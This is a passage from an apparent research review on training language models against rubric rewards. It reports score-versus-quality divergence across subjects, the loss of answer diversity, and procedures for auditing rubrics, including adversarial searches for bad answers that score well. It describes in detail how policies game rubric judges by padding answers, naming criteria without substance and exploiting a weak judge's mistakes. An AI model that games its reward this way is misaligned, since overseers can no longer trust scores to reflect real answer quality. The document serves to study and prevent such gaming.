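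### Medicine lost most and writing improved

The researchers repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and writing, training a separate model for each subject. To compare subjects, they used the four general criteria described earlier, so the medical scores below differ from those on the physicians' criteria. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model in a comparison without a rubric, excluding undecided pairs.

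| Subject | Untrained score | Change after training | Range over three seeds | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −31.1 to −26.5 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −11.6 to −10.8 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −9.8 to −4.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +13.9 to +19.5 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

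The results in medicine and writing are clear because the criteria and both judges agree. In dialogue, the trained model scored lower on the four criteria but won more of the decided comparisons with both judges. It lost most of its points on the criterion for needless material. For both judges, the value of the additions apparently outweighed the extra reading, although the margin was small for GPT-5.6-luna. Calling the dialogue result a failure based on the four criteria alone would be misleading.

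The researchers do not know why writing improved. They suggested that writing models may work new material into a piece, while the other models add it at the end. But when they placed the same added material inside answers rather than at the end, scores changed little. Writing also had the lowest starting score, and so the most room to improve, and a story or report may need more text than an answer to a medical question.

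The rubrics may explain part of the difference. The medical rubrics gave more credit than the others for naming an item without explaining it, which gives a policy an easy way to gain points. Science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while those for the other subjects had 27 to 32 positive ones. Because each subject had its own kind of rubric, four subjects are too few to tell whether the task or the rubric caused the difference.

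### When the decline begins

Yang and colleagues graded their models every 20 training steps to see whether they got worse from the start or improved first and declined later, which a comparison at the end of training can't show. They used both the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a reference judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6). They tested the medical models on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 difficult conversations, and the science models on 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions with rubrics. The results here come from their runs with every criterion active at every step, the baseline for their method of dropping criteria at random.

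In medicine, both judges' scores for Qwen3-8B rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points, to about 46 percent at step 600. A stricter reference judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone couldn't make its scores fall while the training judge's rose.

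The same pattern appeared at three model sizes. The table compares the highest reference score with the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Each peak is the best of about 30 readings, so it probably overstates the model's true best score a little. That matters for the drops of 3 to 5 points in medicine, but it can't account for the drops of 16 to 22 points in science. Late in training, every answer from the 8B science model hit the length limit, so some of the lost points may have come from unfinished answers.

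A weak training judge doesn't always lead to this collapse. Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in science, and their panel's score fell only from 35.7 percent at step 250 to 35.3 percent at step 450. Their base model and test questions were both different, so we can't tell which difference prevented a collapse.

Appropriateness in the *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* experiments, by contrast, fell without first improving. The researchers retrained the medical model and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. Its score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and reached 23.8 by step 300.

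The two studies used different models and training settings, so their step counts may not be comparable. They also measured different faults. Yang and colleagues had a better judge apply rubrics that, like the training rubrics, mostly describe what a good answer contains, so their scores fall when the model stops including that content. The physicians' criteria also penalize content that gets in the way of the main advice, a fault that can appear much earlier. A developer who stops training when a reference judge's rubric score peaks may therefore stop too late.

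### Where rubric training helped

Rubric training also brought gains, some of them on tests that do not use a rubric. In the *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* experiments, ordinary rubric training in science raised Qwen3-4B from 41.1 to 44.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond and Qwen3-8B from 42.9 to 49.8 percent. The smaller model's gain is uncertain because one of its three seeds finished below the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the answers with reference answers, the dialogue models rose from 12.9 to 17.3 and from 19.1 to 24.8. On MedQA, the smaller medical model lost 2.6 points and the larger one stayed level.

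Gunjal and colleagues make the strongest case for rubrics as a reward. They also used several kinds of reward to train models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then tested the models on another 1,000.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Marks out of ten | 23.9% |
| Marks out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
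| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric improved the score whether or not a reference answer was available. A sixth model, fine-tuned on expert answers, scored 20.4 percent, so imitation isn't always the better choice. Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of several sizes, models trained with rubrics scored between 25.0 and 27.9 percent, compared with 22.0 to 25.4 percent for models trained on plain marks.

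These results conflict less with the losses above than they seem to. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the evaluator, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would appear to improve on HealthBench. The multiple-choice gains on GPQA-Diamond don't have this problem. In the best method, the judge also read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark out of ten instead of adding up scores for separate criteria, so it could mark down an answer that missed the main point.

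The two studies also started from different models. Gunjal and colleagues used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been tuned to follow instructions, so almost any sensible reward would teach it something about answering questions. Mahmoud and colleagues used the tuned version, whose answers were already fairly concise and relevant, so training had more room to make them worse.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with other rewards, while the three studies of damage compared models with and without rubric training. None of those three studies included a control model trained on plain marks out of ten, so we don't know how much of the damage is specific to rubrics and how much would come from training hard against any language model's judgment. A developer who has to choose some reward might still do best with a rubric, even if the trained model is worse than the original in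 some respects.

### How far the evidence reaches

The loss is best supported in medical answers, where two research groups found it using different models and judges. Both groups compared answers without a rubric, and one also scored them on held-out criteria. The evidence is mixed for science and comes from a single study for dialogue and writing.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues all include researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and one of them, Yunzhong He, co-wrote all three papers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from a team that included a ByteDance intern, but it used RubricHub for three subjects and Gunjal and colleagues' dataset for science. If RubricHub's rubrics are unusually long or unusually likely to reward lists, that would affect all three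 studies of damage. None of those three studies trained a model against rubrics written by people. Gunjal and colleagues did, but they tested that model only on HealthBench's rubrics.

The studies also include few repeated runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three seeds for its main comparisons, while Mahmoud and colleagues used one throughout and Yang and colleagues used one in nearly every case. None of the three studies had human experts compare answers from the trained and untrained models, so the claim that answers got worse rests on judgments made by language models.

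Every model in these experiments belongs to the Qwen family, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The best evidence on larger models comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who repeated their medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reference panel scored the larger models higher, but they exploited the judge's mistakes just as readily. At all three sizes, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the smallest model and step 200 for the middle one. For the largest, it was highest at the last checkpoint, step 400, so that run shows no decline.

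These runs tested only whether larger models exploit a weak judge. The researchers did not report rubric-free comparisons for them, so it is unknown whether rubric training also makes a 32-billion-parameter model's answers more complete but less correct and concise. The evidence for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots is only indirect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that OpenAI's recent evaluations penalise longer answers on HealthBench. That suggests that longer answers can raise rubric scores for those models too, but it does not show that rubric training made their answers worse.

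## Checking whether answers have become alike

A model's average rubric score can hold steady, or even rise, while its answers become more alike. For a single prompt, the average depends only on how often the model gives each answer and what that answer scores:

$$\text{average score} = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y)$$

A model's average score is $\sum_y p(y)R(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $R(y)$ is its score. Copies of one good answer therefore have the same average score as different answers that are equally good. Variety can also rise while quality falls, as when a model starts to write nonsense. A developer has to measure both, and should look for variety among answers that are at least acceptable.

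Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) show in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO on average keeps the relative shares of correct answers the same, so a solution that starts out twice as common as another stays twice as common. But each update uses only a small sample of answers, so the shares also change by chance. Nothing corrects these changes, so a rare solution can disappear.

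Rubric scores push the model more steadily toward higher-scoring answers, because answers seldom tie. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which magnifies small differences. Suppose half the answers in a group have headings and the answers are otherwise identical. Those with headings get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the rubric gives headings one point or five. Almost all answers can end up with headings this way, even if headings add little to the total score.

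### One prompt or many prompts

A model may give nearly the same answer each time it receives a particular prompt. It may also use one template for every prompt, with the same headings in the same order. Either can happen without the other. A developer can find repetition by sampling many answers to one prompt, and can find a template by comparing single answers to many unrelated prompts.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) also distinguishes variety among answers from a range of views within one answer. A criterion such as "names three possible causes" rewards range within an answer. If every answer then names the same three causes, a person who reads one is better informed, but sampling nine more for ideas adds no new causes.

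### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The model's options for each next token | Whether those options differ in meaning |
| Word-sequence overlap | Phrases that answers share | The same idea in other words |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical summaries of meaning | A shared layout |
| Repeated openings and headings | Fixed wording at set places | A template with changing words |
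| Judge comparing sets | Whatever the instructions specify | Whatever the instructions exclude |

Training software often records token entropy, so it is easy to monitor. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy there is $-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, which is usually averaged over all positions. *PrAg-PO* (2026) points out that token entropy measures local uncertainty, while variety is a property of whole answers. Entropy over whole answers would be a better measure, but nobody can compute it in practice for a language model.

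Average token entropy can be much higher for a model whose stories vary less. Suppose a model chooses among ten equally likely stories with its first token and then outputs the chosen story for 1,000 tokens. Its average entropy is $\log 10 / 1000$, or about 0.002. Another model always writes the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 300 of the 1,000 positions. Its average entropy is about 0.21, some ninety times higher.

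Experiments have found similar mismatches. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), token entropy could not distinguish ordinary GRPO from GRPO with a reward for diversity, although the model trained with that reward gave answers that differed more in meaning. On question answering, ordinary GRPO had the lowest entropy but the most functional diversity of the methods compared. A fall in entropy can also be an improvement. In a maze test in *BODHI* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning became more certain in corridors with only one way forward.

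Distinct-n measures variety in wording by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of sequences. Self-BLEU measures how much of each answer's phrasing also appears in the others. Long texts reuse common words, which lowers distinct-n, so a developer should cut answers to the same length before comparing a rubric-trained model with a terser one without that training.

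Embedding similarity can catch paraphrases. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector $e_i$, and the usual score is the average cosine over all pairs of $n$ answers:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

No single cutoff in average similarity score separates varied answers from repetitive ones. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected metaphors from models before any instruction tuning. One model's metaphors comparing time to a river had an average similarity of 0.69, while its metaphors comparing nostalgia to a time machine averaged 0.91, even though each group repeats a single idea. The score is more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

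Counting repeated openings and headings is crude but works well across prompts. The developer extracts the first few words and the ordered list of headings from each answer, then reports how many answers share the most common version of each. A judge that compares two sets of answers can also detect a common plot or line of argument, but its verdict depends on how its instructions define variety.

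### Five answers with one structure

Suppose somebody writes that they keep arguing with their brother and asks what to do. A model gives these five answers.

| Answer | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That sounds exhausting. | Pick a calm moment, listen first and admit your part. | A counsellor could help too. |
| 2 | Sibling rows hurt. | Try writing him a letter, avoiding old grievances and suggesting lunch. | Consider family therapy. |
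| 3 | I'm sorry you're both struggling. | Take a week apart, then ring him, then agree some rules. | If nothing changes, see a mediator. |
| 4 | Fighting with family wears anyone down. | Ask what upset him, repeat it back, propose one small fix. | Professionals can support you. |
| 5 | How frustrating for you. | Set a time limit, stick to one topic, end on something kind. | Some people find therapists useful. |

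No two-word sequence appears twice across the five answers, so distinct-2 is 100 percent. The openings all differ, and none of the answers has headings. Yet every answer offers sympathy, makes three suggestions and recommends outside help. If a judge labels each answer by its structure, all ten pairs match.

If answers 4 and 5 were replaced with one that asks what the arguments are about and one that explains a single suggestion in depth, only three of the ten pairs would match, while distinct-2 could still be 100 percent. The structural label also misses some differences, because answers that suggest a letter and answers that suggest a week apart can share a label despite giving different advice. A developer who wants to compare ideas should label the suggestions separately.

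These five answers all respond to one prompt, so the developer has to ask about something else to see whether the model reuses their structure. If a question about a broken boiler also gets sympathy, three suggestions and a recommendation to call a plumber, the model is probably using a template.

### Templates and entropy in rubric training

Entropy was low when Yang and colleagues found repeated headers and placeholder lists late in training. For the 8-billion-parameter science model, whose late answers all reached the length limit, entropy averaged 0.295 over steps 300 to 600. It averaged 0.347 when the researchers randomly dropped criteria from the reward at each step, and 0.356 when they dropped similar criteria together. The medical runs followed the same order, with smaller gaps.

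Such templates may come from their training rubrics. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so putting a bulleted summary at the top of every answer can earn credit each time. Other criteria fix the layout or wording for one prompt, so any two answers that meet them all will look alike. For example, the rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury, requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

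Mahmoud and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy style criteria with long, heavily formatted answers. They present this as a plausible way for a model to raise its score, but don't claim to have proven that it caused the changes they measured.

The entropy figures are weaker evidence of sameness than the description of the answers. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.295 and 0.347 correspond to about 1.34 and 1.41 equally likely choices per token, a modest difference. Repetition within an answer also lowers entropy, because a header is easy to predict once it has appeared several times. A model could therefore have low entropy even if its answers did not resemble one another. Yang and colleagues did not report whether they compared answers in pairs, and they trained each of these models only once.

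### A direct comparison of variety

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sets of stories directly in *RISE-RL*. Their method, also called RISE-RL, first shows the policy up to five important criteria that its answers often miss. It trains the policy on the resulting answers that score above the policy's ordinary average, then stops showing the criteria and continues with GRPO. The researchers compared three versions of Qwen3-4B, which were the initial model, one after ordinary rubric training and one after RISE-RL.

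Each model wrote six answers to each of the 32 prompts in CreativeWriting-V3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then read two anonymous sets at a time, in three random orders. It compared their wording, organisation, viewpoint, tone and imagery, and gave a separate overall verdict from −3 to +3, where 1 means that one set is slightly more diverse. The researchers averaged the overall verdicts for each pair of models into a margin $\bar{\delta}$ and converted it to a score between 0 and 1:

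$$s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{\delta}}{6}$$

RISE-RL's average score was only 5.8 percent above the initial model's. Each comparison splits one point between two models, so the three models' scores average 0.5. If the initial model scored about 0.5, the gain was about 0.029, or 0.17 on the judge's original scale. That is about a sixth of the way from "no meaningful difference" to "slightly more diverse", and with only 32 prompts it could be due to chance. The researchers report the result for ordinary rubric training only in a chart, so the 5.8 percent figure does not show how much variety a fixed rubric removes.

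The judge was also instructed not to require different plots or themes, since the prompt may fix those, so six stories with the same plot could still count as diverse. It received only the first 6,000 characters of each story and could not have detected a repeated ending after that point. This limit may matter because both rubric-trained versions of the larger Qwen3-14B ended a sample story about a gladiator with a word count and notes on how the story had met the request. The initial model's story had neither.

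Entropy changed far more than the judged variety of the answers. Early hints raised Qwen3-14B's entropy from 0.9 to 3.5 on writing tasks. After the hints stopped, entropy fell while benchmark scores kept improving. When the researchers left the hints in place, entropy stayed high but the writing score ended 2.8 points below its peak, so high entropy is a poor target in itself.

### How much of the sameness comes from the rubric

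A model's answers can be alike before any rubric training. Fortier and colleagues tested four models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families after each stage of training, collecting 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7. Training on human preferences and then on tasks with checkable answers raised similarity only modestly. The same questions tended to have the most uniform answers at each stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between stages.

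The researchers then asked base models, which have had no instruction tuning, for metaphors on five topics. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave varied comparisons for time, including a rubber band and a worm. After the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start, 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river. OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85 percent of cases, and Qwen3 did so in 76 percent.

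New ideas were hard to introduce. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich, but the model still favored comparing time to a river. The set had to contain five to seven copies of the sandwich example before the model adopted that comparison. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies preferences a model acquired earlier.

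Other studies attribute more of the loss to later training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar cite experiments by Kirk and colleagues (2024) in which variety survived instruction tuning but dropped notably after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *BODHI* also found less variety in meaning after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, based on 128 continuations from each of 200 starting points, which a judge grouped by meaning. No rubric was involved, so a loss of variety after rubric training doesn't by itself show that the rubric caused it.

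The findings are compatible if a model already favours certain ideas and later training makes it use them more often. Fortier and colleagues did not test a rubric reward, and their metaphors covered only five topics. They noticed more formatting, such as bold text, after the final stage. A rubric is more likely to cause shared headings and lists, which are often among its criteria, than a shared preference for river metaphors.

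To separate the causes, a developer should train copies of the same model on the same prompts with the same optimiser and change only the reward. Yang and colleagues come close, but both of their rewards are rubric scores. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would also suit this test, because they mainly differ in how the reward combines criteria, but the researchers measured quality rather than variety. A fuller experiment would include these models:

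- the untrained model, to show how much sameness was already there
- a model trained on the fixed rubric
- a model trained on plain marks out of ten from the same judge, to show what happens without separate criteria
- a model trained on random rewards, to estimate chance drift
- a model trained on the rubric score multiplied by a diversity score, to show how much of the loss is avoidable

*Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward of the last kind, which multiplies an answer's quality by its diversity and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. Because of the multiplication, a good answer that copies others doesn't score well, and neither does an unusual answer that is nonsense.

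Suppose 40 percent of answer pairs share a structure before training, 55 percent after training on marks out of ten, and 80 percent after training on the rubric. Training on the judge's marks would account for 15 points of the 40-point rise, and the use of a rubric for the other 25. The comparison is fair only if both models have moved about equally far from the original, which KL divergence can measure, because a model that has learned less will usually keep more of its variety.

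### When sameness does no harm

Whether variety is good depends on the task. Dhingra argues that answers should agree on facts and safety but vary in creative work and open questions. They should also vary when they portray people, since a model that keeps portraying the same few kinds of people leaves others out. One request can call for both agreement and variety. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should always get the same correct information about drug interactions and the same warnings about dangerous doses, along with a range of possible treatments.

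Before measuring variety, a developer should write down which parts of an answer ought to vary and which ought to stay the same, and count repetition as a loss only in the parts that should vary. For the sudden headache in the earlier example, every reply should begin by telling the person to go to hospital. A fixed layout can also help a nurse who reads fifty summaries a day, as long as each section contains something useful, but the same layout would be a nuisance in fifty short stories.

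## Auditing a rubric before training or selecting against it

The tests described so far need a trained model. A developer can catch some of the same problems earlier by examining the criteria and scoring a few hundred answers from the untrained model. The four steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

### Step 1: Classify the criteria and add up their weights

An answer meets a presence criterion by including something and an absence criterion by avoiding something. The developer sorts every criterion into one of these groups and adds up the weights in each group. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model do this for the rubrics of 500 of their prompts and for HealthBench.

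| What the criterion checks | Type | Training rubrics | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| States facts, topics or lists of items | Presence | 70.6% | 48.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Has a certain style or format | Presence | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Is factually correct | Absence | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | Absence | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Other | Neither | 1.1% | 1.4% |

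Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight in the training rubrics and 76.1 percent on HealthBench, while absence criteria carried 8.6 and 22.5 percent. Under the training rubrics' weights, an answer that met an extra tenth of the presence criteria by weight would gain 9.0 points, more than the 8.6 it could lose by failing every absence criterion. On HealthBench, an answer would have to meet an extra 30 percent or so of the presence criteria by weight to offset that loss.

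The sign of a weight doesn't reveal a criterion's type. All the weights in the training rubrics were positive, so a typical absence criterion there gives credit when the answer contains nothing made up. A penalty for leaving something out, like the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric, is a presence criterion. If an empty answer would earn the credit, the criterion is an absence criterion. An empty answer would meet a criterion against made-up content but fail one that requires a mention of risks.

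The developer should check a sample of the labels by hand. The classifier labelled one HealthBench criterion as requiring a list, but it requires an explanation of how the features of several skin conditions overlap. That mistake doesn't affect the totals, because both kinds are presence criteria, but confusing presence criteria with absence criteria would.

Absence criteria are scarce partly because they are harder to write. A writer with a good reference answer can list the facts in it, but has to imagine the mistakes other answers might make. For the headache question, a doctor could list the likely causes in a minute but could never list all the false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues make the same point about answers that are bloated, off-topic or overconfident.

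A broad criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every error in one line, but the judge must check every claim without being told what to look for. The criterion is also pass/fail, so once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower its score on that criterion.

Nobody has established what share of a rubric's weight should be on absence criteria to be safe, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave experiments with reweighting to future work. A low share is a reason to look harder in the later steps. Even with a high share, the absence criteria may not cover the errors a model will make.

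### Step 2: Look for generic and duplicate criteria

Generic criteria such as "is well organised" can encourage the templates described earlier. To find them, the developer can group similarly worded criteria across the whole training set, then record how many prompts each group appears in and how much weight it carries. Recurring criteria are a concern when a fixed heading, summary or disclaimer would satisfy them on every prompt. Others recur for good reason, such as the requirement that medical answers be free of false claims.

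Near-duplicate criteria in a rubric raise the weight of whatever they check. Suppose the headache rubric, which gives 2 points for advice on hydration, also gave 2 for "recommends drinking water". Hydration would then be worth 4 points, almost as much as the 5 for referral to urgent care. Answer B, which never mentions a hospital, would lead Answer A by 33 percentage points instead of 23.

Comparing verdicts is a better way to find duplicate criteria than comparing wording. "Recommends ibuprofen" and "warns against ibuprofen" look alike but contradict each other, while "advises urgent care" and "tells the person to go to hospital" mean nearly the same thing but share few words. To compare verdicts, the auditor has the judge grade about 50 varied answers and looks for pairs of criteria that nearly always get the same verdict. Pairs that every answer passes or every answer fails don't count,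 because they would agree even if the criteria were unrelated.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* classed 11.3 percent of its medical criteria as duplicates and another 7.2 percent as formatting. In one experiment, the researchers set the weights of both groups to zero, tripled the weights of critical criteria and penalised needless tests. The model trained this way scored 25.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. Removing duplicates makes the weights easier to interpret, but this result gives no reason to expect it to prevent the damage by itself.

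The same paper prints part of a rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident earns 8, even though the patient's question already includes that fact. A developer should flag any criterion that an answer can meet by repeating the question.

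### Step 3: Edit answers and see how the score changes

Reading the criteria doesn't show how the judge will apply them. A more direct test is to change an answer in a known way and measure how its score changes. ProRubric did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, using edits that imitate what rubric-trained models do. It scored the answers from 0 to 100 with the ordinary additive reward.

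| Edit | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The paraphrase keeps the meaning, so ideally it would not change the score. It changed the average by 1.1 points, so other changes of about that size are weak evidence that the rubric rewards or penalizes an edit. By this standard, it is clear that naming an item raises the score, while recommending a risky test and deleting the key advice make no detectable difference. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its key advice and gains one name would score about 6 points higher.

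Paraphrasing raised scores by 1.0 to 1.7 points under all seven versions of the reward that the researchers tested, so the effect may not be purely random. Rewriting may make answers slightly easier to credit. If an edit involves rewriting the whole answer, the developer should compare the result with the paraphrase rather than the original. Grading the same unedited answers twice would separately measure the judge's inconsistency.

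Deleting the key advice may lower the score so little because, with about 30 criteria, one of them is seldom worth more than a few points. Some of the original answers may also have failed that criterion already, so the deletion couldn't lower their score on it. Repeating the deletion only on answers that had met the criterion would show how much each reason matters.

The test needs a few hundred answers because the effect varies widely from answer to answer. The interval around the 7.3-point change runs from 5.9 to 8.7. If that is a 95 percent interval, the changes for individual answers have a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 50 answers, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points, too large to detect most of the effects in the table.

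The researchers ran a shorter version in the other subjects, with 300 training prompts in each. One edit named an item, and the other added correct, relevant material that they say no criterion called for. The last column shows how the added material affected the share of answers that passed a separate criterion against needless content and repetition.

| Subject | Naming an item | Adding correct material | Answers whose score naming left unchanged | Change in pass rate for needless content |
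|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 | −25.0 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 | −33.6 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 of 300 | −37.5 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 | −31.9 |

Naming earned nothing in science, where a typical criterion requires a derivation. Adding correct material earned at least 10 points in every subject, although it made many more answers fail the test for needless content. An additive score rises only when the judge changes a verdict in the answer's favour, so either some of the added material met existing criteria or the judge gave credit for content that was merely related. A developer who sees such a gain should check which verdicts changed to find out whether the rubric or the judge explains it.

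Edits can also test a single new criterion before it goes into the reward. The researchers tried this with the extra criterion mentioned earlier, which requires an answer to be relevant and to suit the person asking. The training judge failed 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers on it and 56.3 percent of their paraphrases. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7 percent, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1 percent, barely above the rate for paraphrases. The criterion therefore discourages padding but barely penalizes omitting the main advice, a difference that would have been hard to guess from its wording.

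### Step 4: Search for bad answers that score well

The edits in Step 3 test only weaknesses that the developer has thought of. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe an automated search for others. Their system, RubricArmor, uses language models to attack a rubric and repair it in alternation:

1. An attacker reads the prompt and the rubric, writes an answer that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the flaw.
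2. The judge grades the answer. If it doesn't get full marks, the attack has failed.
3. A quality judge who cannot see the rubric decides whether the flaw is real and does serious harm to the answer.
4. If so, a repair model makes the smallest change to the criteria that would catch the flaw.
5. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer loses its full marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

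In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric gets full credit when the better answer scores higher and half credit for a tie. Rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompt averaged 70.1 percent, the best competing method 74.0 percent, and RubricArmor 77.1 percent. RubricArmor's average fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing an answer, and to 72.8 percent when the system wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. Asking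 a model to criticise its own rubric therefore works less well than making it write a bad answer that passes.

RubricArmor scored 12 to 13 points higher than direct generation on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, but only about 4 points higher on the two chat sets. A repaired criterion can include the correct result of a calculation, which isn't possible for a task like giving advice on a family argument. The benefit for open-ended tasks, where developers most need rubrics, may be closer to 4 points.

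The attack also counts only answers with full marks, so it would miss Answer B in the headache example, which scores 62 percent and still outscores the answer that sends the person to hospital. A repair that makes the bad answer fail one criterion lowers its score substantially in RubricArmor's own rubrics, which averaged fewer than five equally weighted criteria on JudgeBench. In a rubric with 30 equal criteria, the same repair would lower the score by only about 3 percentage points. For a long rubric, a developer should therefore count an attack as successful whenever the bad answer outscores a good one.

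The same model also plays every role except the judge that applies the criteria, so the attacker and the quality judge are likely to miss the same false claims. Using a different model as the quality judge, or having an expert review some of the confirmed flaws, would reduce this risk.

### Comparing candidate rubrics on pairs of answers

Repairing a rubric can add criteria that sound sensible but make answers worse. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect such criteria. The researchers had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from public benchmarks. Two other models then judged which version was better, either by reading both rubrics or by comparing answers written to satisfy each one.

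| Comparing model and method | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading rubrics | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing answers | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, reading rubrics | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, comparing answers | 77% | 76% | 65% |

In five of the six tests, models that read the rubrics chose correctly less than half the time. They may have preferred the longer list. A developer who asks a model to review a rubric by reading it could easily end up with a worse one.

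The paper's method starts with an empty rubric and tests each proposed criterion with two comparisons. In the first, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. This comparison alone favours the criterion too easily, because the edit can leave the answer incomplete. In the second, the model writes the best answer it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits it to comply. The method keeps the criterion only if the complying answer wins both comparisons.

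Suppose a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two steps. Removing both steps from an answer leaves only "29", which is worse than the original. But another answer could explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that step in two doesn't improve the answer, so the method rejects the criterion.

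The paper justifies comparing answers with a theorem. Let $\pi$ be the untrained model, $g(x,y)$ the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $S$ the set of answers that meet every criterion in the rubric. Suppose training produces the policy $q$ that always answers from $S$ and otherwise stays as close to $\pi$ as possible. For any such policy,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi(S)$$

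The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $\pi(\cdot \mid S)$, the untrained model restricted to answers that meet the rubric. The average quality after training is then the average of $g$ over those answers, and a developer can estimate it without training.

Real training can fall well short of this assumption. By the end of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the model's answers met only 42.7 percent of the rubric by weight. A policy can reach a score like that by meeting different sets of criteria, and the theorem doesn't cover which set it meets.

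On the same nine sets of answer pairs, the full method averaged 79.2 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for direct generation and 76.0 percent for the best competitor. The full method's average dropped to 76.1 percent without the test on answers that ignore the criterion, and to 74.3 percent when the model compared the rubrics' text instead of answers.

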